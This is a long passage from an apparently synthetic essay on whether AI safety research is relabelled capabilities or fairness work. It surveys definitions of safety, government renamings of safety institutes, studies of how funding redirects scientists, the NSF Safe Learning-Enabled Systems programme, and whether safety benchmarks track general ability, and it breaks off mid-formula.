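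Coxon's resignation only superficially resembles the one that the defender thought would have happened, because his complaint was different. He was leaving a capabilities job in pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities from huge amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Coxon had not called either company's safety work fake. Coxon thought it inadequate to the pressure it was under. In his view, researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would otherwise get there first, and private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

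Coxon's time at Anthropic had also been short. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from an interview that Coxon had been there for four months and had left two months before his shares would have vested. The three years suggested by the headline in Fortune was his total time at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared for the future because a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

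The case therefore gives little support to the charge of safety-washing. If anything, it counts slightly against it, because a man who gave up money to attack his employer publicly made no such accusation. The evidence is slight because his four months in pretraining may not have taught him much about how the safety teams chose their projects. The case also shows that some people who leave Anthropic will criticise it publicly, which weakens Habryka's explanation for the silence, though people who had signed non-disclosure agreements may have felt less free to speak.

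Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, as Stanciuc reported. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger defended the company's efforts but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems and was not clearly on course to find one. A safety team that existed only for publicity would be unlikely to admit this publicly. But Hubinger's candour can't show whether any given project is useful, because a team can be honest about the size of the problem and still work on the wrong part of it.

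Coxon's posts also set off a large public argument about motives. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. A common accusation was that a paid influence campaign was behind the warnings. Johnston examined the attackers' own connections and found that many had ties to the AI industry, to political groups working for it or to the White House. Johnston concluded that the accusation fitted the accusers as well as their targets, while accepting that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too. Some of the most active attackers had no known ties to the industry, and Johnston had picked the accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so the analysis can't be used to estimate how common sincere doubts are. But when both sides have financial backers, knowing who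 funds them does little to settle whether AI is dangerous.

### Curiosity instead of concern

The MATS mentor who complained about shallow projects would rather select people for curiosity about how intelligence works than for concern about risk. That curiosity could be about theory or about the neural networks that AI companies build. A curious researcher may keep working past the first result that looks useful, which might satisfy a worried one, because the explanation still doesn't make sense. The mentor's example of a fellow attempting deep and rigorous work was someone whose core assumptions the mentor thought were wrong, so this was not just a way of favouring people who agreed.

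The mentor's view undermines the case for selecting applicants for their concern, but it isn't quite a case for ignoring motives, since curiosity is a motive too. Applicants can fake curiosity just as they can fake concern. Unlike concern, curiosity alone gives a researcher no particular reason to hesitate before publishing a discovery about how intelligence works, even though the discovery could help people build more of it.

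Habryka was fairly open to the idea. For Lightcone, Habryka wanted to hire people committed to its mission, but felt much less strongly about the field as a whole. Habryka could imagine being excited by a programme like MATS that aimed at an ambitious understanding of intelligence. Habryka also said that most of the MATS mentors who seemed to be doing good research did not necessarily know what mattered most for the field. If so, researchers can do good safety work without good strategic judgement, at least when somebody else can point them to a worthwhile problem.

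Such a programme would need mentors willing to run it. One person with no PhD or coding skills had hoped to spend their time at MATS thinking, writing and being challenged until they found a thesis worth pursuing. Most of the mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis, and the person was unsure whether to apply.

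## Disputes over whose work deserves the name "safety"

People who work on AI safety disagree about what the term covers, which makes a charge of relabelling harder to judge. Suppose a researcher tests a model that ranks job applicants, finds that it scores women below equally qualified men, and retrains it until most of the gap disappears. A few years ago the researcher would have called this fairness research, but now submits the same paper to a workshop on AI safety. This is relabelling, because only the name is new, but it misleads nobody if safety always included reducing discrimination.

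### Safety as the prevention of catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2024), for *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit long concerned with existential risk, asked people to name their specific worries, such as deepfakes. Albergotti agreed with them and argued by analogy that few people would want the US agency that protects workers from physical harm to police discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions as well.

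Their worry about dilution is partly about money. If a donor who fears extinction gives $10 million for "AI safety" and half of it goes to papers on hiring models, only half funds the research the donor intended, however good those papers are. The worry is also political. An attendee at a March 2024 meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti that a broad definition mixes content moderation with the risk of bioweapons, and that conservatives might come to see all of AI safety as "woke AI".

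Yudkowsky also guessed that people who study AI bias were broadening the vocabulary on purpose, to stop work on preventing extinction. Mike Solana, an executive at the investment firm Founders Fund, also thought the confusion was deliberate, but blamed people who wanted to advance diversity policies. Neither gave Albergotti any evidence about intentions. A simpler explanation is that researchers who regard discrimination as a harm may find it natural to call preventing it "safety".

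*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already suggested a way to avoid this dispute by using "existential safety" for threats to humanity's survival and "safety" for problems with present-day systems. Solutions to present-day problems may also work on more powerful systems, or they may fail there and leave people falsely confident. Ethical problems may also become existential as AI gains influence. Under these definitions, the hiring paper could keep the name "safety" or "ethics", but its author would have to argue for any connection with human survival.

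### Safety as the prevention of harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a much wider boundary, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They reject the narrow view, which they call the Catastrophic Conception. They also reject an Engineering Conception, which would admit only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system could fail and estimating how likely each one is. This requirement would exclude much of the theoretical work on why an advanced AI might seek power, which nearly everyone counts as safety research.

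Critics of the narrow view argue that it splits up work that belongs together. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods are largely the same whatever the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, so a researcher who studies only the bomb-making instructions may miss the shared cause.

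Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a field open to all harm reduction would prevent more harm. Projects against catastrophe would get priority only if they deserved it on their merits. This argument is less persuasive, because it depends on funders being able to compare the merits of a hiring study and a study of how an AI might escape human control. If they can't, a separate field with its own budget protects work whose benefits come late or never. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that catastrophe work would not get priority, and its supporters fear the same.

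Their definition covers the invented hiring paper but does exclude other work. It may exclude a method that helps rejected applicants understand and challenge a decision, since the method offers redress to people already harmed and need not prevent further harm. It would often exclude a paper arguing that nobody can measure fairness, because on their account safety research assumes that the outcome is harmful and measurable. Questions about who may legitimately hold power mostly fall outside it too.

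Those last questions are central for the philosopher Seth Lazar and for Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Their 2023 article in Science, *AI safety on whose terms?*, deals more with how to approach AI safety than with which work counts as safety. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says they opposed a narrowly technical approach and wanted researchers to study AI as part of the social systems around it. Albergotti quoted Nelson's view from the article that making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. For the hiring model, this would mean asking why the employer wants the ranking and what power it gives the employer over applicants, as well as correcting the scores.

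In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) call for a "pluralistic conception" that treats AI safety as a continuation of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They keep existential risk in the field, but not as its defining subject. They mention bias among the concerns they want to include, though none of the eight risk categories in their literature review is named for it. The hiring paper might not have got into that review. They searched for papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords, and dropped those that were specific to one application and offered no wider lesson.

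| Boundary | What counts as AI safety | The hiring paper |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Conception | Work against catastrophic harm from future systems | Out, unless its author shows that it helps with such systems |
| Engineering Conception | Work that uses the methods of safety engineering | In only if it uses those methods |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Work aimed at reducing any harm from AI | In |
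| Lazar and Nelson | Technical risks together with their social causes and effects | In, though correcting the scores is only part of the job |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | A wide range of risks, present and future | In by their conclusions, doubtful by their search rules |

None of these verdicts depends on whether the paper's bias test measures anything beyond general ability, because a badly designed study can still belong to the field.

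The two camps have more in common than the table suggests. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a meeting of safety and fairness researchers that Lazar helped to organise at Stanford in November 2023. Harding is also one of the two philosophers above. At the meeting, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT started from an argument that people use to show why advanced AI is dangerous. Suppose someone wants several things but can tell a powerful system to pursue only some of them. Under mild assumptions, the system eventually sacrifices the others without limit to get a little more of what it was told to pursue.

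Hadfield-Menell then applied the argument to neglected people instead of neglected wishes. In this version, anyone whose interests the designers leave out ends up worse off than before, not just without the benefits. Audience members questioned how well the mathematics fits real systems, since it treats the interests as independent of each other. But someone who accepts the argument as a reason to fear extinction can't easily dismiss it when the neglected people are job applicants.

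### Who had the word first

Nelson told Albergotti that AI safety had always covered a mixture of issues and that other people were now trying to narrow it. But Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade, a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term, while people who studied bias or surveillance thought of themselves as working in separate fields.

The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh supports Nelson less strongly than it first appears to, because it shows that a lot of research fits a broad definition of safety, but not that the researchers called their work safety. They began with 2,783 papers and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and the few papers on existential risk fell into the smallest of the eight categories. Their methods favoured this result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and a researcher who writes about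 robustness to mislabelled data may never have described the work as AI safety. They also left out web forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. They acknowledge these gaps in coverage.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour the broad view but concede that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They also quote an influential 2016 agenda that defined the problem as harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of real systems, with no reference to extinction. Most likely, engineers had long used "safety" broadly, people worried about catastrophe did much to popularise "AI safety", and usage was mixed within a few years, so neither side has an exclusive claim to the term.

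Some academics accuse the narrow group of relabelling. Researchers who study language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic work and so "reinvent" existing methods. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that researchers have tried to explain how neural networks work since the rise of deep learning, often under the name "explainable AI". If the complaint is right, some safety researchers have given old methods a new name, probably without knowing it.

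The choice of definition also affects how much researchers can gain by relabelling their work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine two papers that report similar experiments on present-day models, only one of which presents them as a lesson about future systems. Under the narrow definition, only that one counts as safety research. A few sentences in an introduction can therefore decide whether a paper qualifies, and the people most likely to write them already believe in the catastrophic view. A broad definition removes the need for those sentences but makes the label easier to claim, because researchers can argue that almost any improvement in accuracy reduces harm by reducing mistakes. A funder can avoid much of this problem by naming the harms it wants to reduce. If a grant is for preventing extinction, submitting the hiring paper as "safety" is misleading whichever definition is best.

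### Governments change the name

Governments have also changed what counts as AI safety for political reasons. When Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he asked it to cover risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but quoted Kyle as promising that its work "won't change".

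Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and matched what the public expected of such a body. Other programmes in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. He also wrote that risks might come from the models themselves, so he did not confine the institute to criminals and hostile states.

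Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" by the explicit removal of bias from the remit of the government's institute. He thought it unclear whether anyone still had a plan to address it. His objection and Kyle's promise may both be sound. Nelson had complained in 2024 that the government's institute was concentrating on technical problems with future systems, so the government may have cut more from the stated remit than from the daily work. The hiring paper would have fitted Sunak's description of the institute but not Kyle's, although discrimination itself had not changed in between.

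The US government made a similar change. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 blueprint dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as "pro-innovation". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quoted Lutnick's complaint that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

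### The charge that censors have moved into AI safety

The word "censorship" came back in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought AI risk to a huge audience. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the leading companies to give outside evaluators continuing access to their models, similar to what employees have. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked such plans in *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (2026). Sacks wrote that trust and safety teams, which enforce the rules on social media, had censored conservatives, and that the new plan was to put "unfireable EA minders" into every AI company. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations and funds much AI safety research.

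Three days later the Foundation for Freedom Online made the charge more specific in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), describing some AI safety experts as "regulatory migrants" from efforts to counter disinformation. Its leading example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to banning Trump or simply restoring his account, such as delaying his posts by seven days or making people answer comprehension questions before they could see posts that broke the rules. In 2023 Ovadya joined a committee advising OpenAI on Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme that offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. He also published an essay, "Reimagining Democracy for AI".

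These facts support the claim that Ovadya moved from one field to another, though both jobs concerned who should decide what a powerful system shows people. The facts are much weaker evidence that he relabelled his work, since neither the programme nor the essay has "safety" in its title. The Foundation, not Ovadya, calls him an AI safety researcher. The charge also depends on how safety research is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include work on misinformation, so by their definition a specialist in it was already in the field.

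The Foundation's other main target is METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models. The Foundation objects to the METR chief executive's support for open borders and to METR's work with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the US government. Neither objection is evidence that METR's staff relabelled their work as safety. According to Transformer, METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and others came from funding and recruitment groups linked to effective altruism. These backgrounds may be a reason to question METR's independence, but they differ from the career path the Foundation describes.

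Both sides have something to gain. The Foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, and has itself brought an established subject into AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* the reply that this was a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Johnston sorted the attacks into nine types, including the claim that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and found that all nine rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped spread the attacks and also pays for some political campaigning against AI regulation.

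On the other side, Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer and a large funder of the research that Transformer covers. Transformer disclosed this, and reported that funders, evaluators and company researchers are often friends, housemates or couples. It found that people generally dealt with these conflicts in good faith, but a critic who distrusts the field has no obvious way to check that from outside.

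### What the replies establish

The fullest reply, by the blogger Scott Alexander, answers a different accusation. Some critics think AI companies talk about danger to advertise their products, distract people from present harms, or persuade governments to ban smaller competitors. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, for instance, Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down.

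*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) begins with people who have no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Alexander adds that two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and isn't worried. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, which is too strong for Hinton, who worked at Google until he left to speak out.

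Alexander also points to people who gave up money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He and Alexander both helped to write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI taking over, so he is not an independent example. Even so, risking that much money is better evidence of sincerity than a statement.

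As for company leaders, Alexander argues that Amodei can't have adopted his worries about AI to sell Anthropic's products, because he voiced them before the company existed. In October 2013, before OpenAI existed either and when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about the risks of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped rival organisations could cooperate.

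Matthew Petti is hostile to the AI safety movement but agrees that its beliefs are sincere. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, he describes an "almost religious belief" in superintelligence shared by company researchers and the people who warn against them. He objects to the movement because he expects it to result in less openness and a monopoly over the technology.

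Alexander makes a strong case that companies did not invent the fear of AI catastrophe. He offers less on whether a company's current proposals serve its interests, because a sincere executive can still prefer rules that hurt competitors. He hardly addresses the charge about former disinformation specialists, who are not company leaders and may never have said anything about extinction.

His evidence also has little bearing on relabelling, since a survey of what researchers fear doesn't show what they study. Most of his named examples are famous people who took up the subject before it paid well, whereas critics of careerism worry mainly about those who came later.

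## Whether researchers change their work or only its name when funding moves

No one seems to have directly measured how much AI safety research is older work under a new name. But other sciences have had similar booms, and economists and sociologists have studied whether the scientists who sought the new funding changed their work once they got it.

### What it costs to move a scientist

In most grant competitions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), medical researchers propose whatever they like, but sometimes the agency sets money aside and calls for research on a topic it has chosen. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to make one of the most detailed estimates of how much extra money it takes to move scientists away from their existing work.

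Myers matched potential applicants with calls, which gave 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. Scientists applied in only about one pair in 1,800. For each pair, an algorithm compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications, and scored them as similar if both made heavy use of topics that are rare elsewhere. Myers then modelled the chance of applying as

*F*(*s*) + *G*(*p*) + δ*n* + other factors,

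where *s* is the similarity, *p* is the money on offer and *n* is the number of rivals the scientist expects. Dividing the effect of money by the effect of similarity gives the rate at which scientists trade one for the other.

Getting a scientist to move to a project one standard deviation less similar to their own work took a fourfold increase in funds. The abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would be an average one. The virologist would want about four times the money to choose the second. Similarity mattered most at the very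 top of the scale, where being in the top percentile had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

If machine learning researchers behave like this, new funding for AI safety will mostly attract people in neighbouring subjects, who can apply without changing their work much. Some of them will already have been doing safety research, and others will only be able to describe their work that way. Because Myers's measure is based on text, it can't distinguish between these groups, or between a scientist who borrows the funding call's vocabulary and one who takes up its subject. Real changes of direction may therefore be even smaller than the estimate implies.

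The fourfold figure itself shouldn't be applied to AI. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a virologist can't easily use it for something else. Someone who studies why language models make arithmetic mistakes could switch next month to studying why they deceive people, using the same computers. Real switching is probably much easier in machine learning, so researchers have less reason to fake it, although rewriting an introduction is easy in every field.

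### What happens after the award

Myers studied who applies. Other researchers have followed scientists' publications after a grant, and their results conflict.

In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) matched British scientists whose funder had set the topic with similar scientists who had chosen their own, 10,475 people in all. They sorted papers into topics by citations, so giving a paper a new title wouldn't change its topic. Scientists on set topics changed direction more, so the funding led to some new research. Both groups tended to return towards their old interests when the grant ended.

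Evidence from American energy research is more encouraging. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) found that funded scientists moved closer to the grant's topic than matched scientists did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency that seeks out people new to clean energy, and smaller for general calls. But *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, a study of Swiss and Norwegian grants by RoRI, a research institute that studies funding, found no clear evidence that grants with set topics shift researchers' work more than open grants do. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive focus, but the same researchers' other papers changed much less. A funder that read only the papers it had paid for would therefore overestimate its influence.

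Swedish evidence casts doubt on the idea that grant money itself changes what researchers study. In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) compared winners, rejected applicants and people who had never applied. Applicants moved towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but rejected applicants moved about as much as winners. Writing the proposal may have changed their plans, or they may have applied because they were already moving towards the topic. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have settled which.

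Only one of these studies comes close to measuring relabelling. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared what European and American health projects promised with what they published. Funders' priorities clearly reshaped the project descriptions but had a more moderate effect on the papers. Applicants may have written what the funder wanted and then carried on much as before, or they may have tried to change and found it hard. The study attributes the gap to constraints on how health knowledge is produced.

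A real change of topic is not always better than a change of name. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) warns that pulling teams away from familiar topics could make their research less influential. A grant may be better spent on a robotics group's continued good work on robot safety than on its first attempt at studying deception.

### The nanotechnology boom

Nanotechnology is the nearest precedent for a fashionable label that attracts a lot of funding. The US Congress appropriated about $20.9 billion for it between fiscal years 2001 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. As early as 2003, Eric Drexler, who did much to popularise the word, complained in *Nano a gigantic label*: "Work that scientists have been doing for decades is now being relabeled nanotechnology."

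Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley (2013), in *Hedging your bets*, tested whether companies used the nanotechnology label accurately. They interviewed 59 executives at 51 firms between 2004 and 2006, and checked public documents to see whether each firm worked at scales of 1 to 100 nanometres. Only 31 did. Of the executives at firms with the technology, 46% claimed the label. Of those at firms without the technology, 25% claimed the label outright and another 46% hedged, using the word in some settings and avoiding it in others. One founder used the firm's full name, which included "Nano", when that helped and an acronym when it didn't.

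Granqvist and colleagues found no statistically significant link between having the technology and using the label. With only 59 people, that is weak evidence that no link exists, and firms with the technology claimed the label almost twice as often as firms without it. The interviews do show that many executives chose the label for the benefits they expected from it. Some firms that could have used it honestly avoided it because they expected the hype to collapse.

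Similar hedging occurs in AI. The Anthropic fellows' paper on training without human answers came out of a programme with "AI safety" in its name, but its abstract presented the method as a way to improve leading models. Renaming can also be accurate. One executive thought the word "nanotechnology" described their firm's work exactly, although the firm had been making the same kinds of products for 50 years and nanotechnology had emerged as a separate field only in the last 10.

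The comparison between nanotechnology executives and AI safety researchers has two weaknesses. The executives were selling to investors who often couldn't judge the technology, whereas other specialists usually review a researcher's papers. AI safety also has no agreed equivalent of nanotechnology's 100-nanometre limit, which people disputed but which Granqvist and colleagues could use to identify a firm whose products were too big to qualify.

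Grodal (2018), in *Field Expansion and Contraction*, traced the same field from the early 1980s to 2005, this time including scientists. Futurists and government officials first stretched the definition of nanotechnology to bring in money and attention. The money then attracted scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers, some of whom stretched it further. This threatened the original groups' identity and access to funds, so they switched to a narrow definition to keep newcomers out.

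Parts of Grodal's account fit AI safety well. People worried about catastrophe worked to make the subject respectable, and some of them now want to reclaim the name. The account suggests that complaints about relabelling will increase as funding grows, whatever the newcomers are doing, because the older groups have something to lose. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how much relabelling is happening.

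In the Soft Machines blog post *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a nanoscience researcher considers what would happen if the nano money dried up. The writer at first thought scientists would relabel their work to suit the next fashion and carry on, but then decided that the boom had changed academic science in two lasting ways. Scientists had got used to working across disciplines, and they had come to value making devices that do something over testing theories. This is one insider's impression, but it raises the possibility that people may adopt a label cynically and still end up working differently, because they now go to other conferences and have to please other reviewers. Before-and-after comparisons covering only a few years could miss this change.

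### A public programme for AI safety

In *Action* (January 2022), Murphy asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to help get AI safety onto the agenda of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. The NSF was asking for ideas about what its Convergence Accelerator programme should fund in 2023, and Murphy wanted to coordinate the replies.

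Some readers worried about what would happen if the plan succeeded. A reply headed *How high quality do you think the grants the NSF will make* argued that the reviewers might have prestigious qualifications but little understanding of the problem. It also argued that because applications were slow and uncertain, good safety researchers might prefer funders within effective altruism. That would leave "existing academics in related fields", who could reframe their research as safety and dilute the field. The same person agreed that NSF money could raise the field's prestige. In the LessWrong discussion of *Action*, someone suggested steering the responses to the NSF towards concrete, empirical topics such as mechanistic interpretability, where researchers might have less room to stray from the problem.

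The money came through a different programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, which the NSF announced on 27 February 2023 in partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and its associated foundation, Good Ventures. The programme had a planned budget of $20 million over two years, for about nine awards a year of up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards the programme as part of its work on risks from advanced AI.

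To keep out capabilities research, the call excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard measures such as accuracy. This is close to requiring differential safety progress. Applicants also had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, say under what conditions it would hold, and describe how they would test it. The NSF would return a proposal unread if it lacked any of four labelled sections (Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation). The larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system.

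These rules would have stopped someone who just added "safe" to a proposal for a more accurate image classifier, but not a control engineer who had spent twenty years proving that aircraft software stays within its limits. The engineer could have filled in all four sections without changing the work, because the call's description of safety included robustness, reliability under uncertainty and resilience to rare events. Applicants were also all asked to begin their project titles with "SLES", the programme's initials, so the titles would not help identify relabelled work.

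The NSF announced 11 first-round projects worth $10.9 million. Going by its summaries, they divide roughly like this:

| Subject | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots, power grids and other autonomous systems | 5 | Stress-testing self-driving software with rare but realistic scenarios |
| General methods for systems that learn | 4 | Detecting data unlike anything seen in training |
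| Systems that generate text or other output | 2 | Mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from intended behaviour |

Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that faculty at one robotics laboratory, the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, had a part in two of the awards. Researchers with another NSF award under the partnership with Open Philanthropy plan to test their methods on small autonomous cars.

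The forum critic was at least partly right about who would get the money. Much of it went to academics in neighbouring fields, as Myers's results would have predicted. It is much less clear whether those academics reframed their work. An engineer who tries to stop self-driving cars from crashing was already working on safety before Open Philanthropy took an interest, and has no need to rename the work. The better criticism is that a funder worried about advanced AI may have paid for a good deal of sound engineering that is only loosely connected to that worry. Only the Harvard project, on generative AI, mentions the long term in its title.

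Finding out who changed course would require comparing each award with the investigators' earlier papers, and 11 projects would still be a small sample. The summaries contain a few hints that projects continue earlier work. A project led from Illinois will design a system called "Data-enabled Simplex". The name suggests a link to a design that control engineers developed in the 1990s, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complicated one misbehaves. The idea is therefore old, but applying it to systems that keep learning may be new.

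### What paper counts can and can't show

The rapid rise in AI safety papers does not settle whether researchers changed their work or only its name. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted about 110 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019. Safety's share of all papers at the conferences rose only about 28-fold, and the remaining factor of roughly four comes from growth in the total number of papers.

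The total also depends on what one counts.

| Rule for counting | Papers |
|---|---|
| A language model judges the title and abstract to be about safety (three conferences, 2026) | 999 |
| As above, with a known safety organisation or funder behind the paper | 150 of the 954 with full text |
| The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (*A genealogy of AI safety*, 2025) | 1,777 |
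| The title, abstract or keywords contain words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review) | 2,783 before sorting, 383 after |

These figures come from different collections of papers, so they can't be subtracted from each other, but the differences within a row are still informative. Requiring a link to a known safety organisation removes more than four-fifths of the conference papers, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh discarded about six in seven of the papers they started with. Anyone who wants to show that the field is huge or tiny can therefore find a defensible rule for which papers to count.

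Counting papers by keyword cannot detect relabelling. Suppose one researcher has studied noisy data since 2018 and adds "for AI safety" to the title of this year's paper. A second drops image recognition to study whether models hide their intentions, and also puts "safety" in the title. The count includes both papers. A third researcher makes the same change of subject as the second but writes only about "honesty", so the count misses that paper. Classifying papers with a language model instead would probably catch the third, but it would still be hard to distinguish the first two using only their titles and abstracts.

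A better study would follow individual researchers, perhaps starting with those who published at the big conferences before 2021 and later began to call their work safety. Judges would see only the methods, data and experiments from an early paper and a recent one by each person. Without knowing which papers carried the safety label, they would decide whether the two addressed the same question. The study would also need a comparison group of researchers from the same subfields who never adopted the label, because almost everyone in machine learning has changed subject somewhat since language models became dominant.

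If each group had 200 people, the judges might find that 90 of those who adopted the label now study a new question, as do 60 of those who didn't. The other 110 who adopted the label would have changed only the name. The move into safety might explain about 30 of the 90 changes, because the comparison group suggests that about 60 would have happened anyway. Not all of the 110 would be guilty of safety-washing, since some of their old work may already have reduced risk.

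The NSF could run a smaller study of this kind because it has records of who applied to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and was turned down. The Swedish results show that a study of the winners alone might credit the grants with a change that the rejected applicants also made without the money.

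## Whether safety tests measure anything beyond general ability

Judging research by its results requires tests that can distinguish a safer model from one that is only more capable. If scores on a safety test rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can announce progress on safety, or a researcher can claim it in a paper, after doing nothing except train a larger model. Ren and colleagues made the first large attempt to find out how common such tests are, and concluded that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined mostly follow general ability.

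### How the comparison works

Ren and colleagues presented the study at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. It used language models that anyone can download: 27 base models, trained only to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to answer users.

Ren and colleagues began with 12 tests of general ability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then standardised each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no test would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.

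They then reduced each row to a single ability score. A plain average would give every test the same weight. Principal component analysis gives more weight to the tests that best separate the models. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the standardised score of model *i* on test *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test, the ability score is

*a*ᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂.

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so a model that does well on one ability test usually does well on the others. Adam Khoja (2024), one of the authors, presented the work to other safety researchers in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. In the discussion, an author guessed that a plain average would have given very similar results.

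The last step was to rank the models by ability, rank them again by their scores on a safety test, and compare the two orders. Ren and colleagues first reversed some of the safety scores so that a higher number always meant safer. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

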